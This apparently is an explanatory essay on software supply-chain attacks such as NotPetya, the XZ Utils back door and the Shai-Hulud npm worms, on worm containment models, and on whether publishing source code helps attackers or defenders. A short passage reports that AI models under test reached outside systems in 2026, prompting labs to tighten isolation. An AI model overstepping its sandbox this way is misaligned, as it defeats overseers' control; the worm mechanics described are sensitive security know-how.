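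The altered release of Dates could also expose the game, even though the game uses nothing that depends on Dates. Suppose the author of Invoice also wrote Sound. If the altered release runs on her computer and steals the credential she publishes with, the attacker can alter Sound as well, which exposes the game's 100 machines. A diagram of dependencies does not show that Invoice and Sound share an author.

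Real chains are much longer. According to the Russian news report *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), 1,703 packages depend on keyv, a JavaScript package for storing data, and keyv is downloaded 154 million times a week.

New releases also spread quickly because many projects accept a range of versions to get fixes automatically. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how attackers exploited this in May 2026. The latest genuine release of one charting package was 2.2.0, so they numbered their infected release 2.4.0. Any project that accepted all version 2 releases would get it at the next installation. A project can protect itself with a lockfile, which keeps it on exact versions until someone requests an update, but this also delays fixes.

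### NotPetya

M.E.Doc is an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. In the spring of 2017, intruders broke into its maker's update servers and hid a back door in several updates. On June 27 they used it to release NotPetya, which scrambled hard disks and displayed a ransom demand. Victims could not recover their data by paying, because NotPetya kept no key that could undo the damage.

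The update infected only the first machines with NotPetya. The malware then spread by itself, partly through the Windows flaw that WannaCry had used six weeks earlier. It also took passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others. It could therefore infect a fully patched computer if an unpatched one on the same network held an administrator's password in memory.

NotPetya spread mostly inside company networks, and it reached far beyond Ukraine because foreign companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. White House officials later estimated the total damage at $10 billion, and the American and British governments blamed the Russian military. M.E.Doc was a minor program to a company like Maersk, which probably had little reason to worry about how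 the program's Ukrainian developer guarded its servers.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone for years. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began to send him useful changes. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained that Collin was slow and pressed him to accept help. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases, and one released in February 2024 contained a back door.

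The target was OpenSSH, the remote-login program that RedMonk had used as an example of a monoculture. OpenSSH does not use XZ Utils itself, but the makers of several Linux systems had modified it to work with another component that loaded code from XZ Utils. On those systems, the holder of a secret key could have run commands on a server without logging in.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing the speed of other software when he noticed that logins to his machine took half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to the back door and published a warning on March 29, five weeks after the first bad release. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems, though not the stable versions that most servers run. CyberScoop's *Shai-Hulud worm returns stronger and more automated than ever before* quotes Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium as saying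 the attack showed how compromising one project "could potentially hijack the entire world." The back door could not copy itself, but whoever held the key could have used it to start a worm.

The project had given Jia Tan the right to publish, so he did not need to steal a credential, and stricter passwords would not have stopped him.

### Shai-Hulud: a worm that publishes packages

The Shai-Hulud worms use the npm registry to copy themselves. The first infected package appeared there on September 14, 2025. Nicholas Weaver, who helped write the 2003 taxonomy of worms, called the outbreak "a supply chain attack that conducts a supply chain attack" (Krebs on Security, 2025).

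The loop starts when a developer installs an infected package and the worm inside it runs. It searches the machine for credentials, including npm tokens, which let a program publish without a password. With a token, the worm finds the developer's other packages, adds a copy of itself to them and publishes them as new releases. Other developers install those releases, and some have tokens too, so the loop repeats. The original worm infected up to 20 of each victim's most popular packages. Unit 42 reported that a version from August 2026 targeted every package the account could publish.

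Infected packages keep working normally, which helps hide the worm. Shai-Hulud is a virus if a virus is defined as a program that needs a host, but it sends out its own copies over a network and is generally called a worm.

Shai-Hulud cannot spread from most of the machines it infects, because their owners don't publish packages. Suppose 1,000 machines install one victim's infected packages before the registry removes them, and one in 400 belongs to someone who publishes packages that are not yet infected. Each infected publisher then infects 2.5 others on average, and the outbreak grows. If the registry removed the packages in a third of the time, that average would fall to about 0.8 and the outbreak would die out. Code Red spread directly from server to server, so nobody had a similar central point from which to control it.

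In September 2025, npm removed infected packages and blocked uploads that carried known signs of the worm. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido told Krebs on Security that the worm had infected no new packages for about six hours, but he warned that one accidental infection could restart the spread.

A second version appeared in November. CyberScoop reported that the worm had infected almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 GitHub repositories in less than 24 hours. Later counts put the total at nearly 800 packages. The worm posted stolen credentials publicly, so other criminals could use them too.

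### The waves of 2026

After smaller attacks in April, a group called TeamPCP released a new version on May 11. It started with TanStack, a collection of tools for building websites. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* reports that this was the first wave not to begin with a stolen credential.

TanStack's automated build system ran some code from changes proposed by strangers, and that code could write to storage shared with the release process. The attackers left a file there. Eight hours later, a maintainer approved an unrelated change, which started a genuine release. The planted file ran and took a short-lived publishing credential from the build machine's memory. Within six minutes, the attackers had published 84 infected releases of 42 packages. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had counted 169 infected packages on npm and others on PyPI.

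This version also checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and if the owner had canceled it, the worm deleted the owner's files. Victims therefore had to remove the worm before they canceled the token. Uninstalling the infected package was not enough, because the worm also changed settings in Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and in the code editor VS Code so that it would run again.

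The next evening, someone published the worm's source code. Unit 42 warns that anyone competent could therefore have carried out the later attacks. A wave on May 19 infected 323 packages in about an hour. On June 1, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish at least 32 packages infected with a worm derived from the released code.

The August variant, ChainDrop, began with keyv on August 4. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how attackers took over a keyv maintainer's GitHub account, added the worm to the project's main code and immediately published a release. Like the May version, ChainDrop tried to restart itself through both Claude Code and VS Code. In the copy that Unit 42 examined, only the VS Code route worked, because a file needed for the Claude Code route was in the wrong place.

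### Packages, versions and victims

Reports of ChainDrop's size appear to conflict. TechRadar's headline, *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, gives the number of versions as the number of packages. The article quotes Aikido's finding of at least 868 packages across 1,381 versions. A package is a named product and each release of it is a version, so a worm that infects the same package five times adds one to the package count and five to the version count. In *ChainDrop npm Worm*, Likhith (2026) counted fewer packages than Aikido but many more versions.

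| Wave | Infected packages | Infected versions | Versions per package | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 11, 2026 (npm only) | 169 | 373 | 2.2 | Unit 42 |
| May 19, 2026 | 323 | 639 | 2.0 | Unit 42 |
| August 4, 2026 | 444 | 2,212 | 5.0 | Likhith |
| August 4, 2026 | 868 | 1,381 | 1.6 | Aikido, in TechRadar |

Likhith's figures date from 18:10 UTC on the first day, when the number of infected packages was still rising. That could explain why Aikido found more packages, but not why it found fewer versions. Each list must therefore include entries that the other lacks. If both are accurate, ChainDrop infected at least 868 packages and 2,212 versions.

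The counts for September 2025 also differ. Krebs on Security reported at least 187 packages, while GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) says the company removed more than 500. The lower figure was an early minimum, and GitHub may have counted versions rather than packages, but neither source explains the gap.

The number of victims is much harder to estimate. The "two billion monthly installs" in Muncaster's headline refers to all downloads of the affected packages in a normal month. That is about 2.8 million an hour, so even if every package had been infected for the full four hours, there would have been roughly 11 million downloads. Many of those would have been older, clean versions specified by lockfiles, and automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. The first infected release of keyv was 6.0.0, so projects that accepted only version 5 would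 not have installed it.

Unit 42 saw ChainDrop run in 10 separate environments (customers' networks or similar systems). This count is a minimum, because one company can observe only some of the world's computers. The number of affected organizations is probably far higher, but the download figures are little help in estimating it.

### What the registries changed

After the first wave, GitHub decided to retire npm's old long-lived tokens and require stronger two-factor authentication, such as confirming a login with a physical security key. New tokens would expire after seven days by default and 90 at most, according to the security company Socket. The November wave came a few weeks before the old tokens were due to stop working. Eriksen thought the new rules would have limited that wave significantly.

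GitHub also encouraged trusted publishing, in which the registry gives a project's automated build system a short-lived credential, so developers have no permanent token for a worm to steal. But Socket notes that the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, did not recommend trusted publishing for critical projects. The May wave justified that caution, since the attackers took the credential while the build system was using it.

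The packages in both the May and August waves also had valid provenance, a signed record of the project and build process that a package came from. The records were accurate because the packages came from the genuine build systems, which were running the attackers' code. Like code signing, provenance can confirm where a package came from but not that it is safe.

In June, GitHub limited what strangers' code could do in build systems, which closed the route that the attackers had used against TanStack. It also made accounts for important packages read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address, according to its summary of the year's changes. The August attackers got in through a maintainer's GitHub account instead.

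npm 12, which came out in July, stopped running packages' installation scripts unless the user allowed them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced. Most Shai-Hulud waves had used these scripts to start the worm. ChainDrop used them as well, only a month later, and still spread, presumably because many developers had not upgraded or were using other tools. The change came late. Robert points out in a blog post that pnpm, a rival program for installing npm packages, had done the same 18 months earlier.

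Another worm avoided installation scripts. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, describes a September attack on two packages that give AI agents memory, one on npm and one on PyPI. The worm ran when someone used the packages, so blocking scripts at installation did not stop it. It could have used stolen tokens to move between the two registries, but researchers found no sign that it had infected other packages.

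npm had meanwhile started to hold each new release for five to 15 minutes while software scanned it for malware. In September, four packages got through with exactly the same worm as the wave of May 19, as Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports. Security companies had published that worm's digital fingerprint months before, so this was a failure to catch a known program rather than an example of the limits Cohen proved.

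The most recent reported wave of the Shai-Hulud family, in October, involved a single package. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that attackers added the worm to Tensorlake's source code under a maintainer's name, and the project's own release process published it a day later. Supply-chain attacks without worms have also continued. In November, attackers used maintainers' accounts to put a back door in bee-js and a related desktop program, according to Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck* (2026).

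### Should a person approve every release?

In September 2025, Weaver proposed the simpler rule that every registry require a person to approve each publication using phishing-resistant two-factor authentication. He thought this would throttle such attacks before they could spread. Even a worm that can use a stolen token hundreds of times in an hour could not easily get hundreds of people to touch their security keys.

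Developers automate releases so that an urgent repair can go out while its author is asleep, and so that a project with dozens of packages can update them together. Automation can also be safer. Part of the XZ back door was in the release files that Jia Tan prepared but not in the project's public source code, so an automatic build from the public code would have left that part out.

npm adopted a compromise in May 2026. Under staged publishing, as GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains, an automated system can still build and upload a release, but nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. This keeps most of the benefits of automation. An urgent repair has to wait for a person, but only for a few minutes if one is available.

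Approval would have helped against most Shai-Hulud waves, because they published releases no maintainer had planned. It would help less against an attacker who changes a release the maintainer expects, since few people inspect every file before approving. It would not have stopped Jia Tan, who could have approved his own work, or the intruders who controlled M.E.Doc's update servers.

The larger problem is that staged publishing is optional. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available, Adding a Human Approval Step* (2026) quotes a developer who called it a "band aid" and another who said it would help only "if maintainers actually use it." The release systems for keyv and Tensorlake published infected versions without human approval, although staged publishing was available by then.

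A third commenter described the feature as "a reduction in spread rate", meaning it was not a cure. But a reduction may be enough if it brings the worm below the epidemic threshold. Weaver's rule would not have to cover every package to achieve this. Protecting the most popular packages should prevent most of the spread, as with the hubs in a network. Requiring approval only for those packages would spare the many small projects whose releases reach hardly anyone.

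## Containment and what it costs

Containment is any measure that limits how far or how fast an infection can travel. For example, requiring a person to approve each release of a popular package would slow a worm while leaving the registry open to everyone. Other measures limit who can connect to a machine, how quickly it can contact others, what may pass between machines, or how many machines have the flaw that the infection exploits. Each measure also blocks or delays something people want to do.

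### Four ways to lower b

In the growth equation, a worm's early spread depends on b = sN/2^32, where s is the number of addresses each copy tries per second and N is the number of vulnerable machines. This assumes that every attempt reaches its address. If only a fraction p of attempts get through, b becomes psN/2^32, and a defender can lower p, s or N.

| Measure | What it limits | Term it lowers | Legitimate use it can block |
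|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls and segmentation | Who can connect | p | Public services, links between departments |
| Rate limits | How fast a machine contacts others | s | Newsletters, network surveys, file sharing among many machines |
| Filters | What may pass | p, for traffic that matches | Harmless data that resembles the worm |
| Patching | How many machines stay vulnerable | N | Work during restarts, older programs that the patch breaks |

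*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) describes two ways organizations responded to the Code Red worm. Some used firewalls to refuse all outside connections to their web servers, which kept the worm out but also shut out their visitors. Others had routers that could filter traffic for text the worm always sent, so they could block the worm and keep their sites open. But someone had to identify that text first, whereas a firewall can stop a worm that nobody has seen before.

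Patching interferes least with normal use because it removes only the flaw, but it is slow. Moore and colleagues report that most of the machines Code Red could infect took 16 days to get the patch, and that thousands still lacked it after six weeks. Some of that delay is reasonable, since an organization may need to check that a patch won't break its other software. Automatic updates have shortened the wait, but they can also send a faulty update to everyone before anyone has tried it, as happened with CrowdStrike's file.

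### How quickly a defense must react

Moore and colleagues studied how quickly a network would have to react to contain a worm. They simulated one like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among the 2^32 addresses and each infected machine trying ten addresses per second. They counted a defense as successful if no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours. They thought specialists would need at least about that long to prepare a repair.

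A few lucky early hits can speed up an outbreak considerably, so the researchers ran each case at least 100 times and required a defense to succeed in 95% of the runs. With no defense, the worm infected an average of 55% of the machines in four hours, but planning for 95% of the runs meant allowing for 80%.

They compared address blocking, which refuses all traffic from machines the system has identified as infected, with content filtering, which refuses any traffic that contains a known sample of the worm. At first, they assumed that every machine took part and received each warning at the same moment.

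Address blocking worked only if it cut off each infected machine within 20 minutes, which agrees with the epidemic threshold. A copy making ten tries per second takes an average of 2^32/(10 × 360,000) seconds, or about 20 minutes, to find its first victim. Blocking copies sooner keeps the outbreak below the threshold.

Content filtering allowed two hours because one sample was enough to stop every copy, including those on machines nobody knew were infected. But if each copy of a worm looked different, the system would need a new sample for every infected machine, and filtering would work no better than address blocking.

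Faster worms left much less time to respond. At 100 infection attempts per second, address blocking had to start within three minutes to keep the worm to 10% of the machines, and content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 attempts per second, even content filtering had to start within two minutes. Slammer spread at roughly the speed of this faster worm, since it made about four times as many attempts per second but had about a fifth as many possible victims.

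### How many networks must take part

No real system would include every machine, so Moore and colleagues also simulated partial coverage. They used the 11,582 separately run networks listed in the internet's routing records for July 19, 2001, the day Code Red spread. They assigned 338,652 machines that Code Red had infected to these networks. They set the reaction time for content filters at two hours, which had been short enough with full coverage.

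When 75% of customer networks filtered traffic at their borders, the worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters at the 20 largest internet providers limited infection to a minority of them, and filters at the 40 largest kept it below 5%. Filtering at large providers is more effective because they carry other networks' traffic. The ten largest covered 88% of the paths between vulnerable machines.

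Even the 100 largest providers, though, could not keep infections below 18% against a worm making 100 tries per second, however quickly they reacted. They covered 98.9% of the paths, which left 1.1% open. At that speed b is about 28 per hour, so if the open paths were spread evenly, the infection would still grow at 0.31 per hour, or nearly 2,000-fold in a day.

These results probably overstate how well filtering works, because the simulation assumed that the system would recognize the worm and never block harmless traffic. A package registry is better placed to filter than an internet provider, because every infected release on npm has to pass through the registry, where a single filter covers all the paths. The filter still has to recognize the worm, and in September 2026 npm's scanner missed one that was already well known.

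### Slowing down new connections

A rate limit doesn't need to recognize the worm. Williamson proposed one in *Throttling Viruses* in 2002, based on the observation that an infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. An uninfected machine makes connections more slowly, often to machines it has contacted recently.

Williamson's throttle keeps a short list of recent contacts. Connections to machines on the list go through at once, while all others join a queue that releases about one per second. Someone who checks email and opens a file on the office server will usually notice nothing, because both servers are already on the list. A website she has never visited may take a second longer to open. But a worm that tries 4,000 new addresses per second adds 4,000 connections to the queue for every one that leaves it. The growing queue is a sign of infection,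 so the throttle can stop the program responsible. In later tests, it stopped the Nimda worm in less than a second.

If every machine had a throttle, s would fall to about one scan per second. Slammer's doubling time would rise from 8.5 seconds to 11 hours, and Code Red's from 23 minutes to 2.3 hours. Moore and colleagues said the throttle would slow a worm at most tenfold, which is fair for Code Red but far too low for Slammer. They were right that growth would remain exponential, so the throttle only gives people more time to patch.

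The throttle mainly protects other people's machines, which gives an owner little reason to install it. If only half the vulnerable machines had one, the other half would still spread Slammer at full speed, and the worm's doubling time would rise only to 17 seconds. An employer that controls every machine on its network can avoid this problem. But some machines, such as busy mail servers, need to contact many others quickly. They would need exemptions, and their many connections make them especially useful to a worm. The throttle also would not affect a worm that tried only one new machine per second.

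Williamson's *Design, Implementation and Test of an Email Virus Throttle* applies the same idea to email, where a virus sends messages much faster than a person does and to a wider range of addresses. Such a throttle would have slowed ILOVEYOU, but it would also delay a newsletter unless the sender was exempt.

### Worms that install patches

Because worms spread much faster than patches, a worm could be used to deliver a patch. This "beneficial" worm would break into vulnerable machines, repair the flaw and remove itself. It would reach the machines whose owners had ignored every warning, which are the ones that keep an outbreak going.

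The Blaster worm began to spread on August 11, 2003, through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched less than four weeks earlier. A week later, another worm, called Welchia or Nachi, appeared. It used the same flaw to enter a machine, deleted Blaster if it was there, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. It was also programmed to delete itself in 2004.

The argument for Welchia is that an unpatched machine on the internet endangers other people, so its owner can't reasonably claim that leaving it unpatched affects nobody else. Each machine that Welchia patched also left one fewer for Blaster to infect.

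But Welchia caused serious disruption of its own. It sent short test messages to find which addresses were in use, and the combined traffic from its copies clogged networks. It slowed the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps and disrupted check-in at Air Canada. In September, the State Department could not check visa applicants against its watch lists for several hours.

Better programming could have reduced Welchia's traffic but probably would not have eliminated the problem. Welchia had to search quickly to reach machines before Blaster did, and fast searching by many copies overloads a network. A slower version would have caused less trouble but left more machines for Blaster to infect.

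Welchia's author also could not know what each machine was doing when the worm restarted it, or whether the patch would break something its owner needed. Nobody could recall the worm if it contained a mistake. Researchers at Xerox PARC had earlier run useful worms on their own network, with permission. According to John Shoch and Jon Hupp's 1982 account, a damaged copy crashed about 100 machines one night, and restarted machines soon picked up the worm and crashed again. The researchers could end the outbreak only because they had built in a message that told every copy to stop.

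Automatic updates provide most of what Welchia offered, with the owner's agreement and without scanning for vulnerable machines. The case for a beneficial worm is stronger for devices that nobody can update, such as many of the cameras that Mirai infected. But a worm that replaced a camera's guessable password could lock out its owner.

### Why the internet has so little defense built in

Moore and colleagues found that 100 large providers could contain a worm better than thousands of customer networks. But filtering by providers seems to conflict with the end-to-end principle. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), by Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark, gave the classic argument for this principle. Under this principle, the network should not try to provide a function that only the applications at the two ends can perform completely and correctly, except perhaps in partial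 form to improve performance.

The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file between two computers. At MIT, the network checked each packet for errors on every link, and programmers assumed that this made transfers reliable. But one of the machines that connected the networks had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The swaps happened in the machine's memory, where no check applied. They corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printouts by hand. Only a check of the whole file by the receiving computer could have caught every such error. Since that check was necessary anyway, the checks inside the network could at best save some time.

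A provider can see that a stranger is connecting to someone's computer but not whether the owner wants the connection. The remote-access program VNC, Zittrain's example, sends the same kind of traffic whether the computer's owner or a spy is using it. Encryption makes the problem worse because it hides the content from filters as well as from eavesdroppers. A provider then has to let encrypted traffic through unchecked, block it, or persuade users to give up some of their privacy.

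Defenses inside the network also make it harder to introduce new applications. On a network that only carries packets, two people can start using a new program without asking anyone. If firewalls along the way admit only familiar traffic, the program's author needs the cooperation of everyone who runs those firewalls. Many authors avoid this by sending their data as ordinary web traffic, which most firewalls allow. Worms can use the same disguise, so a firewall can let them through while blocking new programs that don't disguise their traffic.

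Marjory Blumenthal and David Clark reconsidered the argument in *Rethinking the Design of the Internet* (2001). They observed that the early internet mostly connected people who trusted one another, and that by 2001 it no longer did. People might therefore want a third party, such as a firewall, between themselves and whoever was contacting them. Blumenthal and Clark accepted this but worried that many such additions, each reasonable on its own, would make the internet less able to support applications nobody had thought of yet.

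A temporary filter against one known worm fits the end-to-end argument fairly well, because it blocks little else and doesn't have to be perfect if computers keep their own defenses. The larger worry is who controls the filter. To stop a worm like Slammer, 100 companies would need equipment that could block any pattern of traffic within two minutes, too quickly for a person to review the decision. Somebody could use the same equipment to block a rival's service or a political website.

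Kondo and Suzuki (2004), in *Quarantine Model Overview*, proposed moving away from a single defended border, which they thought had many security problems and kept new applications out. They would put machines on separate networks according to their level of security, with different rules for each network, so that a well-protected machine could have more freedom than a poorly protected one. The drawbacks of this form of segmentation depend on how finely an organization divides its machines.

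### Splitting a network of 1,000 machines

Suppose a company has 1,000 identical machines on one network, and a worm that gets into any of them can reach all the others. The company could divide the network into 10 segments of 100 machines, one for each department, or 50 segments of 20 machines, one for each team. Machines in different segments could not connect to each other.

A network of 1,000 machines has 499,500 pairs, and the split into departments would disconnect 90% of them. But most pairs never communicate. Suppose each machine regularly exchanges data with 20 others: 15 in its own team, three elsewhere in its department and two in other departments. That makes 10,000 regular connections.

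| | One network | 10 segments | 50 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst infection from one entry point | 1,000 machines | 100 machines | 20 machines |
| Possible connections lost | none | 450,000 (90%) | 490,000 (98%) |
| Regular connections lost | none | 1,000 (10%) | 2,500 (25%) |
| Average infection from five random entry points | 1,000 machines | 410 machines | 96 machines |

Dividing the network into 10 segments saves 900 machines in the worst case but loses 1,000 regular connections. Going from 10 segments to 50 saves only 80 more machines and loses another 1,500 connections. If the worm can enter from only one place, the company should probably stop at 10. But a worm that arrives by email may get in through several people at once. With five random entry points, 50 segments save 314 more machines on average than 10 do, which may justify losing the extra connections.

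Segmentation also slows a worm that tries addresses across the whole company at random. With 10 segments, about nine in ten tries fail, so b falls to about a tenth of its previous value. A worm that tries only nearby addresses, as Code Red II mostly did, would slow down much less, though it still couldn't leave its segment.

The staff will want their lost connections back. If the company restored all 1,000 connections between departments, each machine would again have an average of two links to other departments, and a worm that followed existing links could probably reach almost everyone. Maersk's connection to its Ukrainian office let NotPetya spread this way on a much larger scale. A safer exception would allow only one kind of exchange, such as sending documents to a shared server that never runs them. At the other extreme, putting each of the 1,000 machines in its own segment would amount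 to Cohen's isolation, where an infection could not spread beyond one machine but no machines would be connected.

AI companies face a similar choice when deciding what a model can connect to during a test. After OpenAI models under test reached outside systems in July 2026, the company tightened isolation and internet restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges "significant cost and delays to frontier research." Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to Fortune (2026), and then announced in October that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*).

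## Published source code: whether attackers or defenders gain more

Many software companies keep their source code private to limit what attackers can learn. People have argued for decades about whether this makes software safer. The argument became more urgent in 2026, when AI models began to find large numbers of flaws in published code.

### Secret keys and secret designs

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised designers to assume that the enemy knows how their cipher works, so that only the key has to stay secret. A key is information, such as a long random number, that differs between users. The owner of a leaked key can choose another, but if a cipher relies on a secret design and that design leaks, all its users are exposed until someone invents and installs a replacement. Cryptographers have made Kerckhoffs's assumption ever since, as the Cambridge computer scientist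 Ross Anderson explains in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*.

A well-designed program should remain secure if its code leaks, but this principle does not settle whether to publish the source code of an ordinary program. Most large programs contain flaws that nobody has found yet, and publication may help either attackers or defenders find them first.

### The case for each side

The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known argument for publishing source code when he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." A flaw that one programmer misses may be obvious to another. Hoepman and Jacobs, in *Increased security through open source* (2008), add that users can judge the security of published code for themselves and fix it without waiting for its maker. They limit their argument to general-purpose computers, because owners often can't easily patch the software built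 into other devices.

Opponents reply that attackers can read the code too. It shows them where the program handles passwords or outside input, and which parts are new and therefore likely to contain mistakes.

Raymond's argument also holds only if people read the code. Volunteers mostly fix problems that annoy them, so Anderson doubted that they would study dull code, such as the Linux software for smartcard readers, as closely as an enemy government might. XZ Utils, for example, had depended largely on one volunteer.

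### Anderson's equivalence result

Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) showed that, under certain assumptions, publishing source code helps attackers find flaws by the same factor as it helps testers remove them, so the two effects cancel.

Suppose each flaw has some small chance ε of turning up in a test, and testers fix every flaw as soon as they find it. The probability that a flaw survives t tests is about e^(−εt). After a million tests, a flaw that turns up once in a thousand tests is almost certainly gone. One that turns up once in a billion tests is probably still there, but an attacker is unlikely to find it.

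Suppose also that flaws are spread evenly across levels of difficulty, so that there are as many with a chance between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand as there are in the next tenfold range. The number of flaws with a chance close to ε is then proportional to 1/ε. Adding up the chances of all the surviving flaws gives the probability E that the next test finds one:

E = ∫ ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = K/t

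An attacker's next attempt counts as a test, so its chance of success is K divided by the amount of testing already done, where K is larger for code that had more flaws to begin with. Doubling the amount of testing halves the attacker's chance of success.

Now suppose that the owner hides the source code, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find. The testers' t tests do only as much good as t/λ tests did before, so more flaws survive. But each attempt by an attacker is also λ times less likely to find any given flaw:

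E = (1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

The two factors of λ cancel, so the attacker's chance is the same as with published code. The table shows what happens if only one side has the source, assuming that K is 1, each test takes an hour and testers have spent 10,000 hours. It sets λ at 5, the top of the 3-to-5 range that Anderson quotes for mature systems.

| Testers have the source | Attackers have the source | Average time for an attacker to find a flaw |
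|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10,000 hours |
| No | No | 10,000 hours |
| Yes | No | 50,000 hours |
| No | Yes | 2,000 hours |

A company that tests its own private code seems to be in the third row. Anderson replied that outsiders who try early versions of a product soon do far more testing than the staff. Suppose 50 employees each spend 1,000 hours testing with the source, and 20,000 outsiders each spend 500 hours testing without it. An attacker without the source would then need about 10.25 million hours to find a flaw. If the company published the code and everyone tested with it, the attacker would need 10.05 million hours, so secrecy adds only 2% to the attacker's work.

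### Where the assumptions fail

Anderson wanted to identify the conditions that make open systems safer than closed ones, or the reverse. He did not claim that the two are equally secure in practice.

The model assumes that defenders repair flaws immediately, but vendors can be slow to fix them and customers may delay installing the patch. At one time, IBM fixed a flaw in its mainframe operating system only when customers reported it for the eighth time. When Anderson wrote, most network attacks used flaws that already had a patch. Finding a flaw sooner does little to help defenders if they can't repair it before attackers use it.

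The two sides may also put in unequal effort. Windows and Linux each had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If more users meant more testing, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable. Anderson inferred that Linux either started with better code or had users who found and reported problems better.

A defender has to find every flaw because an attacker needs only one. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker would find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours would find about 1,000 flaws, but would have only a one in a thousand chance of finding the attacker's. Secrecy would help here. If it made flaws five times harder to find (λ = 5), the attacker would need 5,000 hours, and the defender would lose little because testing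 achieved so little anyway. The effects on attack and defence don't cancel out because all the flaws are equally hard to find, so there are no easy ones for testing to remove first.

Flaws can also be related, so that finding one leads to others. Banks used special processors to protect cash machine PINs, and for about 20 years few people outside the payment industry studied these processors. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had delayed both the attacks and the discovery that the design was weak.

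### HAWK: a flaw found before anyone relied on the design

HAWK was a digital signature method, used to show who sent a message or released a program. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK's designers wanted it to resist attacks by future quantum computers. They entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, which publishes every candidate so that outsiders can look for flaws. HAWK survived two years of expert review.

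According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but restoring their intended security would have required keys twice as large. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on July 29, one day after Anthropic published it, according to The Hacker News (2026).

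An important clue had been public for a year. HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that anyone who knew a certain kind of symmetry in the underlying lattice could halve HAWK's security, measured in bits. Mythos found a usable symmetry, and *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proved that it can be used to recover the key. One of several copies of the model working together dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another made it work, which slightly supports the view that more reviewers find more flaws.

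The HAWK case is good evidence for publishing a design before anyone uses it. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its designers could withdraw it at once, and Anderson's assumption of immediate repair nearly held. Public review worked this way before AI could carry out such attacks. In the same agency's earlier competition, researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop. But the HAWK case is less reassuring about software already in use, because owners need time to install a repair.

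### More reports than maintainers can check

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, thought that by June 2026 AI models were as good as almost any security researcher at finding flaws. Valsorda points out that maintainers and attackers can run the same models. Using the models this way may also take little skill. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using them to find flaws that break a program's intended rules without necessarily crashing it, and the simplest worked best.

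Equal access to the models fits Anderson's assumption that publication helps both sides find flaws equally. The assumption of immediate repair holds less well, because someone has to work out which reported flaws are real. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he describes two waves of AI-written reports. The first consisted largely of invented flaws, such as crashes in functions that did not exist. These reports led him to stop paying rewards for reports at the start of February 2026.

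The reports in the second wave were much better and therefore slower to check, and each now takes hours or days. Many describe a real mistake that has no effect on security, and others are duplicates because several people run the same tools. Repairs are usually quick, but the reports rarely include them. Stenberg lists more than 25 other projects with the same problem, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel.

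He also quotes figures from the company Contrast Security showing that checking the results of an AI scan can cost far more than the scan itself. One scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would take one engineer about 44 working weeks and cost $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan.

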